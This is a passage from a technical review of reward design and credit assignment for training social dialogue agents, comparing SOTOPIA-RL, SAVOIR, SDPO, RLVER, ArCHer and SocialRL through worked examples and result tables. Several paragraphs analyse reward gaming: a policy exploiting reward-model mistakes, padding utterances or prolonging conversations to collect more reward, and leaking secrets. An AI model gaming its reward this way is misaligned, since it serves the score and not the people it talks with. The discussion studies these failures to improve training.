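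A fixed cut-off for "highly rated" worked poorly in preliminary experiments because the tasks varied so much in difficulty, so the final method kept a proportion of the conversations instead. GRPO compares attempts within a group for a similar reason, because a score of 6 may be excellent in one scenario and poor in another.

GPT-4, acting as judge, gave the trained model 5.71 on the hard scenarios and itself 5.89, although human raters saw a wider gap. Most of the improvement came from imitating GPT-4, which raised the goal score across all 90 scenarios from 5.07 to 7.27. Self-reinforcement then raised it to 7.62. When Yu and colleagues applied the same training method to a newer 7-billion-parameter model, self-reinforcement raised its score on the hard scenarios only from 6.76 to 6.84 and lowered its score on the full set from 7.80 to 7.36.

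One weakness of this method is that the model learns to imitate every utterance in a selected conversation. If Mia had insulted William and then won the blanket with a good argument, the model would have learned from both the insult and the argument. If a conversation failed because of one bad remark near the end, the model would have learned nothing from the good utterances before it.

### From one episode score to a reward for each utterance

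SOTOPIA-RL gives each utterance its own reward. The method has six steps:

1. GPT-4o plays both sides of a conversation. As judge, it gives the finished episode a goal score G from 0 to 10.
2. The judge reads the whole conversation and rates how much each of the agent's utterances contributed to the result. An utterance with no impact gets 0, one with a moderate impact gets 1 or 2, and one with a significant impact gets 3. These ratings become weights A between 0 and 1.
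3. The reward for the utterance at turn t is its weight times the episode score: r_t = G × A_t.
4. The same procedure gives rewards for relationship and knowledge. The three sets of rewards are each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, then averaged.
5. A reward model, which is a second 7-billion-parameter network, learns to predict this average from the conversation up to and including the utterance. Training minimises the squared error.
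6. GRPO trains the policy one turn at a time, with the reward model scoring each of the 16 alternative utterances.

The judge is told to rate an utterance's importance, "not the quality of the utterance itself". For the goal dimension, though, it is also told to give lower ratings if the partner reacted badly. An utterance that comes after the goal has been achieved should get no more than 1.

Suppose Mia speaks three times in a more successful version of the blanket conversation. She asks whether William is warm enough and learns that he has a thick sleeping bag. She then argues that the fire will soon die and that they could both stay warm under the blanket. When he agrees, she thanks him and offers to make breakfast. The judge gives the episode 8 for goal completion, 3 for relationship and 3 for knowledge. Each product in the table is a weight times an episode score, and the number after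 the arrow is the rescaled value.

| Mia's utterance | Goal | Relationship | Knowledge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about warmth | ⅓ × 8 = 2.67 → 0.33 | ⅓ × 3 = 1 → 0 | 1 × 3 = 3 → 1 | 0.44 |
| Argument for sharing | 1 × 8 = 8 → 1 | ⅔ × 3 = 2 → 0.5 | ⅓ × 3 = 1 → 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Thanks and breakfast | 0 × 8 = 0 → 0 | 1 × 3 = 3 → 1 | 0 × 3 = 0 → 0 | 0.33 |

With the goal reward alone, the argument receives three times as much reward as the question, and the thanks receive none. The argument still receives the most with all three dimensions, but the gaps are much smaller.

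### When the episode score cancels out

The example rescales the rewards within one conversation, using the formula that Yu and colleagues give for each dimension:

rescaled reward = (r_t − smallest r) / (largest r − smallest r)

The formula has an index for the utterance but none for the episode, so, read literally, it takes the smallest and largest values from the same conversation. Rescaling would then cancel out the episode score. Suppose Mia says the same things with the same weights, but William refuses and the goal score is only 2. The goal rewards fall from 2.67, 8 and 0 to 0.67, 2 and 0, but rescaling again gives 0.33, 1 and 0.

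The best argument in a failed conversation would then earn as much as the best argument in a successful one, so the reward model would learn which utterances mattered most within a conversation but not which conversations went well. For relationship, which can be negative, the sign of the episode score would still affect the rescaled values. With a score of −3 and the same weights, they would be 1, 0.5 and 0, so the utterance that contributed most to the damage would earn the least. If the episode score were 0, the formula would divide zero by zero.

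Yu and colleagues, however, say they multiply by the episode score so that utterances in failed episodes count for less. That works only if the rescaling covers many episodes at once. If the goal rewards across the whole dataset ran from 0 to 10, Mia's argument would receive 0.8 when it succeeded and 0.2 when it failed. The paper's formula therefore conflicts with its stated purpose, and anyone reimplementing the method has to choose between them.

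The choice may have mattered less in these experiments than it would elsewhere. The training conversations came from GPT-4o, which scores about 8 out of 10 on SOTOPIA's test scenarios. If it did as well in those conversations, there were few failures to mark down. The episode score would matter much more for a weaker model learning from its own conversations.

### What each part of the reward contributed

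Yu and colleagues compared their method with simpler ways of rewarding the same 7-billion-parameter model. The table shows goal-completion scores on the hard scenarios, with GPT-4o as the judge and the model trained only by imitation as the partner.

| Training | How utterances earn reward | Goal score |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | No reward | 6.76 |
| Uniform, goal | Every utterance gets the same reward | 5.61 |
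| Singular, goal | The most important utterance gets the whole score | 6.64 |
| Scaled, goal | Weights add up to 1 across the conversation | 6.74 |
| Direct, goal | Each utterance gets its own weight from 0 to 1 | 7.21 |
| Direct, goal, relationship and knowledge | Average of three direct rewards | 7.81 |
| The same, without hindsight | The judge sees only the conversation so far | 6.69 |

Uniform credit made the agent considerably worse than it was before reinforcement learning, probably because it gives careless and decisive remarks in the same conversation the same label. The paper also defines uniform credit in two ways. The main text gives every utterance the full episode score, while the appendix divides the score by the number of utterances. Under the appendix's definition, an utterance in a five-utterance conversation earns twice as much as one in a ten-utterance conversation with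 the same result, which would give the agent an incentive to end conversations quickly.

The scaled and direct methods start from the same importance ratings, so the difference between 6.74 and 7.21 comes from forcing the weights to add up to 1. For Mia's goal rewards, scaling would change the weights from ⅓, 1 and 0 to ¼, ¾ and 0. In a conversation with many useful utterances, each would get only a small share. The reward model has to predict that share from the history alone, which doesn't show how many useful utterances are still to come, so direct weights are probably easier to learn.

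Letting the judge read the ending before labeling also made a large difference. Without the ending, its labels produced an agent slightly worse than the one trained by imitation alone. In the $50 bargain, a judge that has read the ending can credit the buyer for asking why the seller is getting rid of the product, even though the question looks like small talk when it is asked. The reward model never sees the ending, but after training on many such labels it can learn that questions of this kind tend to lead to better outcomes.

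To check the labels, Yu and colleagues had four people rate the utterances in 20 episodes. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.64 to 0.77, and the people's ratings correlated with one another at 0.72 to 0.93. Several weaker models also produced ratings similar to GPT-4o's. The judge's ratings therefore roughly match people's, but all of these ratings are guesses about cause and effect, because nobody reran a conversation without the utterance to see whether the result changed. Two later systems, SAVOIR and SocialRL (Fudan), divide the credit in other ways.

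### Why rewarding relationship and knowledge raised the goal score

An agent rewarded only for relationship reached a goal score of 7.24, about the same as the 7.21 of an agent rewarded only for the goal. Yu and colleagues suggest that relationship and knowledge help the conversation flow. In many hard scenarios the partner has to give something up, so it makes sense that goodwill would help. Learning what the partner wants also makes it easier to find a trade. In their blanket example, the trained agent acknowledges how good it feels to be warm, offers to stay close to the fire, and then proposes sharing.

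There is also a statistical explanation. The average of three imperfect labels varies less than any one of them. If the reward model mistakenly gives some phrase a high goal score, a policy that exploits the mistake gains only a third as much from it, unless the reward model makes the same mistake on the other two dimensions. The training curves fit this explanation, because the goal score took longer to level off with three rewards than with one, but ended higher.

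Another experiment helps to separate these explanations. Yu and colleagues used each reward model to pick the best of several utterances written by the imitation-trained model, with no further training. The three-dimension reward model raised the goal score only from 6.76 to 6.85. The goal-only model raised it to 6.97, and the scaled model, which had not helped in training, raised it to 7.20. The three-dimension model was thus no better at choosing the next utterance. Its advantage appeared only when a policy trained against it for thousands of steps, which fits the idea that it is harder to exploit. However, the differences are small, and the hard set has only 14 scenarios.

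Adding believability as a fourth dimension lowered the goal score to 6.30, below imitation alone. Doubling the weight of any one of the three original dimensions lowered the score from 7.81 to between 7.05 and 7.41. Yu and colleagues write in the main text that the weights have little impact, but these drops are about as large as the gain from switching from scaled to direct credit. If they chose equal weights because those weights scored best on these same scenarios, 7.81 is probably somewhat too high.

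The agent trained with the combined reward was also worse at keeping secrets. On the full set of scenarios, its secret score was −0.61, compared with −0.06 for the goal-only agent. Zhou and colleagues note in explaining this dimension that confiding in someone can build trust, and the combined reward favored better relationships without penalizing revealed secrets. A designer who cares about confidentiality would have to include it in the reward.

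The agent also became wordier, averaging 77 words per utterance, against 52 for the goal-only agent and 37 after imitation. In SOTOPIA's original experiments, people averaged 17. Yu and colleagues present the longer utterances as evidence that the agent had not collapsed into short, formulaic replies. But a longer utterance has more room to score well on several dimensions at once, so some of the improvement in score may come from length. Human raters also gave the combined agent the highest goal score, though barely ahead of the goal-only agent's.

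### Using the partner's feelings as the reward

A judge can also take part in the conversation. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to comfort simulated users, with a reward based on the users' simulated emotions. DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, played each user, following instructions that set out a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After every reply, DeepSeek-V3 reasoned about how the reply would make the user feel, updated an emotion score between 0 and 100, and wrote the user's next message to match.

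The conversation ended when the user reached its emotional goal, when the score fell to 0, or after ten turns. The reward for the whole conversation was the final score divided by 100, so a final score of 80 gave a reward of 0.8. Training used 500 scenarios on subjects such as academic stress and conflicts with other people.

In the table, "reasoning" means the model had to write out its thoughts before each reply. Both columns give the average final emotion score.

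| Model | Emotional support | Everyday chat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 13.3 | 37.8 |
| GRPO, no reasoning | 68.3 | 49.2 |
| GRPO, reasoning | 72.0 | 53.0 |
| PPO, no reasoning | 61.7 | 53.4 |
| PPO, reasoning | 79.2 | 62.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, for comparison | 82.4 | 83.3 |

The share of support conversations that ended with the user at a score below 10 fell from 76% before training to 9% after PPO with reasoning. Models trained without the reasoning step tended to fall back on general reassurance, such as telling the user they weren't alone.

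This approach uses one model as both partner and judge, which avoids possible disagreement between two separate models. A reply that upsets the simulated user lowers the score and also changes what the user says next. But the emotion reward measures something different from SOTOPIA's goal score. If Mia told William to keep the blanket and wished him a good night, he might end the conversation content, and the emotion reward would be close to 1 even though her goal score would be 0. An emotion reward suits an agent whose only task is to help the other person, but not one that also represents a principal with its own interests.

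Wang, Ma and colleagues call the emotion scores verifiable because each change follows from explicit reasoning about the simulated user's personality, goals and situation. This is a much weaker sense of "verifiable" than in mathematics, where a program can check an answer. The reasoning shows why the simulated user's score changed, but not whether a real person would have felt the same. The scores do correlate strongly with an established psychological questionnaire about relationships, which is some evidence that they don't only reflect how one model scores conversations. But DeepSeek-V3 simulated the users in both training and testing, so the rise from 13.3 to 79.2 partly reflects practice with that particular simulator. The trained model also improved in everyday chat, but by less, and it remained well behind Gemini.

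### Giving each turn its own objective

One weakness of using the goal score to reward single utterances is that much of a good conversation doesn't visibly advance the goal. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (Wang, Chong and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the model write a strategy before each reply, including an objective for that turn, such as rebuilding trust with a friend who feels neglected. The model then writes the reply based on the strategy, and each stage has its own rewards.

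One reward for the reply measures progress towards the overall goal. The judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scores goal completion from 0 to 10 before and after the reply. If s is the score before and g is the change, the reward is

- ½ × (1 + g / (10 − s)) when the score rises or stays the same
- ½ × (1 + g / s) when it falls

A reply that raises the score from 6 to 8 closes half of the remaining gap and earns 0.75. A rise from 2 to 4 closes a quarter of the gap and earns 0.625, so the same two-point rise earns more when there is less room to improve. No change earns 0.5, and a fall from 6 to 3 earns 0.25.

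The other reward measures how well the reply carries out its own strategy. A judge compares several replies and scores each from 1 to 5. This reward is useful for turns like the buyer's question about why the seller is selling. That question may not change the goal score, but it can still earn a high reward if it is well phrased and the strategy for that turn was to find out how urgently the seller needs to sell.

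The method uses the goal reward when the variance of the candidate replies' goal scores is above 0.3, and the strategy reward otherwise. It then multiplies the chosen reward by a factor that falls as the reply repeats more word pairs from the agent's previous turn.

The threshold is there because judges are inconsistent. Wang, Chong and colleagues took 50 conversations and made eight versions of each with trivial edits, such as an added space or a changed punctuation mark. The judge's scores for the eight versions had variances of up to 0.6. GRPO amplifies this noise because it divides by the group's standard deviation. If seven replies score 7 and the eighth scores 8, the variance is only about 0.11, but the eighth reply gets an advantage of +2.65. With the threshold, a group with so little variance uses the strategy reward instead. A threshold of 0.3 still lets some noise through, since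 trivial edits sometimes produced more variance than that, but the goal score was best at 0.3 and fell as the threshold rose.

The strategy has its own rewards. A judge predicts how the conversation would go if the agent followed the strategy, and checks that the strategy contains both practical guidance and an objective. The model also writes a reply based on each strategy, and the goal reward for that reply counts towards the strategy's reward.

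With GPT-4o as the partner, the results on the hard scenarios were:

| Training | Goal score |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 7.11 |
| Goal reward for both stages | 7.23 |
| Separate rewards, reply stage only | 7.20 |
| Separate rewards, strategy stage only | 7.45 |
| Separate rewards, both stages | 7.65 |

SOTOPIA-RL scored 7.17 with the same partner, and GPT-4o itself scored 6.97. The gain over SOTOPIA-RL doesn't come only from the new rewards, because imitation in the two-stage format had already brought the model to 7.11.

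The goal reward added only 0.12 to that. This reward scores each reply without using anything that happens later, and Yu and colleagues' labels were also of little use without hindsight. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a close comparison, but both suggest that a judge's score for immediate progress is a weak signal by itself.

Most of the further improvement seems to come from rewarding the strategy. When Wang, Chong and colleagues removed one reward at a time, the goal score fell from 7.63 to 7.20 without the prediction of how the conversation would go, but only to 7.50 without the reward for following the strategy. Training only the reply stage, while still switching between the two rewards, did no better than using the goal reward throughout. An objective for each turn therefore seems to help mainly when the agent also learns to choose good objectives.

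## Dividing credit among the utterances of a conversation

When a judge rates the buyer's question as important, the rating depends on a guess about what would have happened without the question. Other methods estimate this by simulating conversations with the utterance missing, replaying the conversation from a weak turn, or training a network to predict how the conversation will end.

The simplest option is not to divide the credit. If the reward arrives only at the end, GRPO gives every utterance in a conversation the same advantage. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) points out that even a mistake and its later repair are treated alike. The model learns nothing from a group of attempts with identical results, and how often this happens depends on the success rate. With a success-or-failure reward and four attempts, all four results match 12.5% of the time if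 the agent succeeds in half its conversations, and 81% of the time if it succeeds in one out of twenty.

### Simulating the conversation without an utterance

Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SAVOIR*, treat the agent's utterances as a team that produced a joint result. To value a set S of utterances, their method takes a finished conversation, keeps only the utterances in S and the partner's replies to them, and has two models continue from there. A judge scores each completed conversation, and the value of the set is the average score:

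v(S) = average of U(τ) over conversations τ that continue from the shortened history

U is 0.5 times the goal score, plus 0.3 times the relationship score, plus 0.2 times the knowledge score. In practice, the average covers two simulated continuations.

The method then divides the total by Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory. Imagine adding the utterances one at a time, in every possible order, and noting how much the value rises when utterance i joins. Its Shapley value is the average of those rises:

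φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum is over every set S of utterances that leaves out i, n is the total number of utterances, and |S| is the number in S. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the utterances in S come before i.

Suppose the $50 buyer asks why the seller is getting rid of the product, learns that the seller is moving on Friday, and then offers $35 with collection on Thursday. The buyer's expected share of the surplus is 0.40 with neither utterance, 0.50 with only the question, 0.60 with only the offer, and 0.80 with both. The question adds 0.10 if it is added first and 0.20 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.15. The offer adds 0.20 or 0.30, so its value is 0.25. The two values sum to 0.40, the whole improvement from 0.40 to 0.80.

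The number of sets doubles with every utterance, from 256 for eight utterances to 65,536 for sixteen. Feng and colleagues therefore use a standard approximation called KernelSHAP. It values a sample of 12n + 2 sets, up to a maximum of 200, and finds the shares that best predict those values in a weighted regression. The weight of a set is

w = (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. With four utterances, sets of one or three get a weight of 1/4, and sets of two get 1/8. Very small sets show what an utterance achieves by itself, and nearly complete ones show what the conversation loses without it.

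An eight-utterance conversation needs 98 sets and 196 simulated continuations. (Feng and colleagues give these figures for sixteen utterances, but their formula gives 194 sets for sixteen, possibly because they counted both speakers' turns.) A reward model then learns to predict the results, and GRPO trains the policy against it, much as in SOTOPIA-RL.

### What the Shapley shares measure

In Feng and colleagues' worked example, one friend wants to finish a level of a video game and the other needs help with a speech. The player speaks four times.

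| Player's utterance | Shapley value | Reward after rescaling to 0–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Says she really needs to win this game | 0.4 | 0.83 |
| Promises to help with the speech in return | 0.8 | 4.17 |
| Offers to finish in five minutes and write a detailed outline | 1.5 | 10 |
| Agrees to get started | 0.3 | 0 |

The value is 5.0 with none of the utterances and 8.0 with all four, so the shares add up to 3.0. The detailed offer alone raises the value from 5.0 to 7.5. When added to the other three, it raises the value only from 6.8 to 8.0, because the earlier promise has already produced some of the same gain.

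Deleting utterances creates conversations that never happened. If the simulation drops the buyer's question, it also drops the seller's answer about the move. An offer to collect "before you move" would then refer to something the seller never mentioned. The seller model might respond with confusion or suspicion, and the value calculated for the offer alone would partly reflect that reaction. Remaining replies can also be out of place, since the partner wrote them after reading the deleted messages.

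The agent also keeps talking during the simulation, so it can ask the deleted question again. A low share may therefore mean that the question was useless, or that the agent would have asked it later anyway. The share is a sensible quantity to train on, but it doesn't measure how much the question contributed to the original result.

A simpler method would simulate continuations of the real conversation from just before and just after each utterance, and credit the utterance with the change in estimated value. The changes would still add up to the total, and eight utterances would need nine values instead of 98. Yu and colleagues note that researchers already use this kind of repeated sampling in mathematics and programming. Feng and colleagues' ablation doesn't test this method, so there is no evidence that the invented conversations are worth the extra computation.

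Another problem is that the final rescaling discards how well the episode went. Shares of 0.04, 0.08, 0.15 and 0.03 would have produced the same rewards. In a conversation where every utterance did harm, the least harmful one would still get 10. Feng and colleagues emphasize the Shapley value's mathematical guarantees, such as giving zero to an utterance that changes nothing. Those guarantees hold for the shares in the middle column but not for the rewards on the right, which the reward model learns.

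### How much SAVOIR's parts contribute

Feng and colleagues tested four versions on SOTOPIA's hard scenarios, with GPT-4o as the partner.

| Credit assignment | Goal score |
|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-RL's hindsight ratings, rerun | 6.68 |
| Simulated value of each utterance alone | 6.89 |
| Shapley division without simulation | 6.96 |
| Both | 7.18 |

The 6.96 is hard to interpret. Feng and colleagues describe that version as giving every set of utterances the score of the finished conversation. Every difference in the Shapley formula would then be zero, and so would every utterance's share of the credit, so the version they ran must have worked in some other way.

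Some of SAVOIR's gain may also come from its choice of weights. SOTOPIA-RL weights goal, relationship and knowledge equally, while SAVOIR gives the goal more weight. With equal weights, SAVOIR scored 6.98, which leaves a gain of 0.30 instead of 0.50 to attribute to the new way of assigning credit.

Differences this small are close to the test's noise. When Wang and colleagues repeated their evaluations on the same 14 scenarios, the standard deviation for a 7-billion-parameter model was mostly between 0.2 and 0.5. The method also needs a lot of data. With 2,000 annotated episodes, it scored only 6.23, below the rerun of SOTOPIA-RL.

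Human judgements are more favourable. Five expert annotators considered SAVOIR's division of credit fairer in 67% of comparisons and SOTOPIA-RL's in 16%. They also rated the trained agent's replies more strategic, at 4.06 out of 5 against 3.41. Like the human checks of SOTOPIA-RL's labels, these ratings show only that the division looks right to people.

### Replaying from a weak turn

An earlier method, *SDPO* (Ma, Kong and colleagues, 2025), replays part of the conversation instead of deleting from it. It starts with conversations that scored below 7 for goal completion. GPT-4o picks a turn that mattered for the goal and could have gone better. The agent then replays the conversation five times from just before that turn, and the method keeps the best replay only if it is better than the original.

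GPT-4o next selects the segment, usually three turns long, that made the better conversation better than the original. Training makes that segment more likely and the matching segment of the original less likely. This is a form of direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse examples without a reward model. The two segments must be the same length so that a constant in the derivation cancels. When Ma and colleagues paired three-turn segments with one-turn segments, training collapsed.

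With GPT-4o as the partner, the goal score across all 90 scenarios rose from 7.53 after imitation to 8.13. Training on single turns reached 7.80, and training on whole conversations reached 8.02. The 0.11 difference from whole-conversation training is small, and each score comes from a single test run.

Both conversations in a pair are real continuations from the same point, which avoids SAVOIR's invented histories. But picking the best of five replays also rewards luck, since the partner may have been more agreeable that time. GPT-4o may also misidentify the weak turn. When three of the researchers checked 40 of its choices, they judged about 27 correct, 11 ambiguous and 2 wrong.

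### Predicting the outcome after every utterance

A value network can divide credit without labels for individual utterances. *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) trains one network to estimate the value of each utterance and another to estimate the value of each state. The target for an utterance is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state after the partner replies. For example, if sellers who mention that they are moving usually accept a lower price, the predicted value of the state after that reply rises, and so does the value of the buyer's question that led to it. A second algorithm then trains the policy word by word, using the utterance's estimated advantage as the reward.

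ArCHer can keep learning from old conversations, whereas PPO needs new ones after each update. In the original experiments, this made ArCHer about 100 times as efficient as PPO in its use of interaction data.

SocialRL (Fudan) also uses a value network, but adds a reward for every utterance. After each utterance, a judge writes two to four pass-or-fail criteria for each of six dimensions. Two dimensions concern the agent's goal: goal advancement (whether the utterance brings the goal closer) and strategic positioning (whether the tactic suits the situation). Relational attunement covers how the agent handles the partner's feelings. The other three cover whether the utterance stays in character, follows from what came before, and is concise and well timed (turn quality). The score for a dimension is the fraction of its criteria that the utterance passes. For the buyer's question, one criterion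 might be whether it asks for information that could affect the price.

The judge also sets the weights of the six dimensions according to the stage of the conversation. Rapport, persona and coherence count most early on, goals and strategy in the middle, and a good ending and the relationship at the end. The reward for turn t is

R_t = 0.3 × process score, plus the outcome score if t is the last turn

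The process reward can outweigh the outcome reward, despite its smaller weight, because the agent receives it at every turn. In a conversation with ten agent utterances and an average process score of 0.8, it adds up to 2.4 before discounting, while success adds 1. The agent can also gain reward by prolonging a conversation. With Wang and colleagues' discount factor of 0.95, reaching the goal one turn later reduces the outcome reward by 0.05 and adds about 0.23 in process reward. The turn-quality criteria treat needless stalling as a fault, which should reduce this incentive.

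PPO combines these rewards with the value network's predictions. For each turn, it computes

δ_t = R_t + 0.95 × V(next state) − V(current state)

Suppose the network predicts a return of 1.00 before the buyer's question and 1.20 after the seller mentions the move, and the question receives a reward of 0.20. Then δ is 0.20 + 0.95 × 1.20 − 1.00 = 0.34, so the question gets positive credit as soon as the seller replies, before anyone knows the final price. The advantage is this δ plus the later ones, whose weights shrink by a factor of about 0.9 with each step.

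### Why the baseline matters more in long conversations

Wang and colleagues argue that GRPO's group average is a poor baseline for dialogue because different attempts at a conversation can be in very different situations by the same turn. Suppose that by the buyer's third message, one seller is about to accept and another is about to leave. The expected returns are 0.9 and 0.1, but GRPO uses the group average of 0.5 as the baseline for both. A message that doesn't change the expected return then gets an advantage of +0.4 in the first conversation and −0.4 in the second. PPO's value network can predict 0.9 and 0.1, which would make both advantages zero.

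These errors cancel out over enough attempts, because a baseline that doesn't depend on the chosen utterance leaves the average update unchanged. In the meantime, they add noise. Wang and colleagues' approximation for the extra variance is

Δ = Σ average of ‖U‖² × (V(s) − μD)²

The sum is over the turns. U is the direction in which the utterance would push the model's parameters, and V(s) is the true expected return from state s. μ is the average reward per turn, and D is the discounted number of turns left. The extra variance is never negative, and it accumulates over more turns in long conversations.

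The comparison assumes an accurate value network. If the network's errors add more variance than Δ, GRPO does better. This could happen early in training or in situations the network has rarely seen.

Wang and colleagues tested the argument by training Qwen2.5-7B with each algorithm, using the same rewards. The table gives the percentage of SOTOPIA-π test conversations in which the trained model achieved its goal with GPT-5.5 as the partner. The judge required explicit evidence of success, so a polite "that sounds nice" counted as failure.

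| Training | Goal achieved |
|---|---|
| None | 52.5% |
| PPO, outcome reward only | 53.2% |
| GRPO, full reward | 53.4% |
| Imitation | 57.9% |
| PPO, full reward | 63.3% |

PPO beat GRPO by a large margin, 9.9 points, but GRPO's result is suspiciously low. GRPO improved the model by less than one point, much less than imitation did. SocialRL (Fudan) samples four conversations per scenario, and if the GRPO run did the same, that small sample alone would have made its group averages noisy. In the RLVER experiments on emotional support, PPO beat GRPO when the model reasoned before replying and did worse than GRPO otherwise.

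*MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that turn-level credit can work without a value network. It rewards each reply for moving a simulated user closer to a state in which their emotional needs are met. It compares the return from each turn onwards with other attempts at the same turn, and combines this with a comparison of immediate rewards across the whole group. On an emotional support benchmark, this raised Qwen3-32B's score from 68.9 to 84.2, while ordinary GRPO reached 73.6. Another algorithm without a value network reached 78.3 with the same kind of per-turn reward, so better rewards and better comparisons both seem to have helped. The main comparison doesn't include PPO, so it doesn't show whether a value network would have done better still.

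### What improved the Fudan agent

Removing each dimension in turn lowered the success rate most for the two goal-related ones. The rate fell from 63.3% to 55.3% without goal advancement, and to 56.1% without strategic positioning. Removing relational attunement lowered it by only 1.5 points, although the relationship score fell from 0.516 to 0.401. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, rewarding relationship alone raised the goal score as much as rewarding the goal did.

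Changing the weights during the conversation also helped. Equal weights gave 58.7%, the best constant weights gave 60.9%, and weights the judge chose for each turn gave 63.3%. A hand-written schedule for early, middle and late turns gave 60.4%, so the benefit may come more from fitting the weights to the situation than from following a standard sequence.

The training worked on all four base models. The table shows success rates averaged over four partners.

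| Model | Untrained | Trained with SocialRL (Fudan) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.5% | 52.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.3% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.8% | 54.7% |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 52.4% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.0% | — |

Untrained LLaMA did as well as trained Qwen2.5, a model of similar size. Comparisons between training methods therefore mean little unless they use the same base model.

### Comparing scores across papers

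Published scores for SOTOPIA-RL vary widely, even with the same base model. All the results below are for Qwen2.5-7B trained with this method and tested on the 14 hard scenarios.

| Who ran the test | Partner | Goal score |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, main results | GPT-4o | 7.17 |
| Yu and colleagues, comparison of partners | GPT-4o | 7.39 |
| Feng and colleagues | GPT-4o | 6.68 |
| Yu and colleagues | Imitation-trained model | 7.81 |
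| Wang and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 4.34 |

Wang and colleagues also used a different judge and their own implementation, so the 4.34 is weak evidence about the other four. The three scores with GPT-4o are more useful. They span 0.71 points, which is more than SAVOIR's reported improvement of 0.50. SAVOIR's 7.18 is clearly above the score from Feng and colleagues' rerun, about equal to the 7.17 that Yu and colleagues published as their main result, and below their 7.39.

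A further problem is that the self-play results, in which each agent talks to a copy of itself, may understate SOTOPIA-RL's performance. On the hard scenarios, Feng and colleagues report 7.81 for SOTOPIA-RL, with an average of 3.80 over all seven dimensions. Both figures match what Yu and colleagues measured with the imitation-trained partner. On the full set, Feng and colleagues report 7.80 and 3.55, which match Yu and colleagues' figures for the model trained only by imitation, whereas Yu and colleagues' figures for SOTOPIA-RL were 8.57 and 3.94. Feng and colleagues say they reran the official code, but the four exact matches suggest that some figures came from the earlier paper, two of them from the wrong row. SAVOIR's 8.43 on the full set is therefore weak evidence that it beats SOTOPIA-RL.

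A published ranking can reverse when competitors rerun the methods. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, SDPO clearly beat imitation. In Wang and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-7B, agents trained with SDPO achieved their goal in 43.9% of conversations, compared with 47.4% for imitation. ArCHer scored 41.6%, slightly below the untrained model. These methods may depend heavily on the base model and the settings, and researchers usually spend more effort tuning their own method than its rivals.

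Feng and colleagues also conclude that reasoning models do badly at social tasks, and suggest that deliberation may get in the way, but their results with older models don't support a general conclusion about reasoning. The models they tested included OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Much of the gap came from self-play: o1 scored 5.69 with a copy of itself but 6.65 with GPT-4o, not far below GPT-4o's own 6.97. In the Fudan tests, the newer GPT-5.5 beat the best trained model by more than nine points. Writing a strategy before each reply also helped Wang, Chong and colleagues' agent reach 7.65 with GPT-4o as the partner.

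### When each method is worth its cost

A terminal reward doesn't require scoring each utterance, and it is the natural starting point when a program can compute a graded outcome. A buyer earns more reward for a $35 deal than for a $40 deal, so attempts that all end in agreement can still receive different rewards. Liu and colleagues' buyer learned to keep 84% of the surplus with a terminal reward, and SocialRL (Microsoft) also rewards only the final result. In the Fudan experiment, a terminal reward based on a judge's verdict of success or failure added only 0.7 points.

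For open-ended conversations, hindsight ratings are the form of turn-level credit that takes the least computation. They need a few judge calls per finished conversation, and the reward model can reuse them throughout training. SAVOIR replaces those calls with about 200 simulated continuations, each of which also needs a judge. Feng and colleagues report a total of about 20 hours on two processors, but they describe the data both as 7,500 episodes and as 7,500 utterances. At 196 continuations per episode, 7,500 episodes would need about 1.5 million simulated conversations, or 20 every second. A dataset of 7,500 utterances is easier to reconcile with the reported time. SAVOIR's extra computation is hard to justify until someone compares the method with the simpler before-and-after simulation.

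SocialRL (Fudan) runs its judge during training. Each of the 100 rounds covers 265 scenarios with four conversations per scenario, and the judge scores every agent utterance in the resulting 106,000 conversations. The ablations suggest that this is worthwhile when imitation has stopped helping and the designer also has the resources for a value network.

Turn-level credit takes little extra computation when the partner is a simulated user whose emotional state the software already tracks. In *EIBench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) give each reply a reward equal to half the fall in the user's negative emotion plus half the rise in the relationship score, both divided by 100. If anger falls from 75 to 65 and the relationship rises from 17 to 23, the reply earns 0.08. Together with a reward for the final state, this raised Qwen3-8B from −22.4 to +22.4 on their benchmark, where 0 means that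 the user ended up no better or worse than at the start. The same simulator supplies the rewards and the test scores, so its mistakes affect both. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes a way to infer turn-level credit without training a separate network for it. In tutoring and recommendation, this approach performed about as well as trained turn-level networks with a fraction of the computation.

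SDPO suits a small budget, since Ma and colleagues trained on only 1,019 pairs of segments. ArCHer reuses old conversations, which helps most when the partner is a person, because each new conversation then costs far more than the computation.

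## Deciding whose payoff counts

In the CaSiNo example, the agent's reward did not depend on how well the other camper did. A designer could instead reward the two sides' combined payoff, the payoff of whichever side does worse (an egalitarian rule), or following a norm such as not cheating someone who has been fair. These rules can reward opposite behaviour in the same situation, and a partner can exploit each in a different way.

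### The prisoner's dilemma under four rules

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table uses the payoffs from *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) and lists the agent's payoff first.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Agent defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

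If the reward is the agent's own payoff, defecting earns one point more than cooperating, whatever the partner does. Two agents trained this way get 1 point each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

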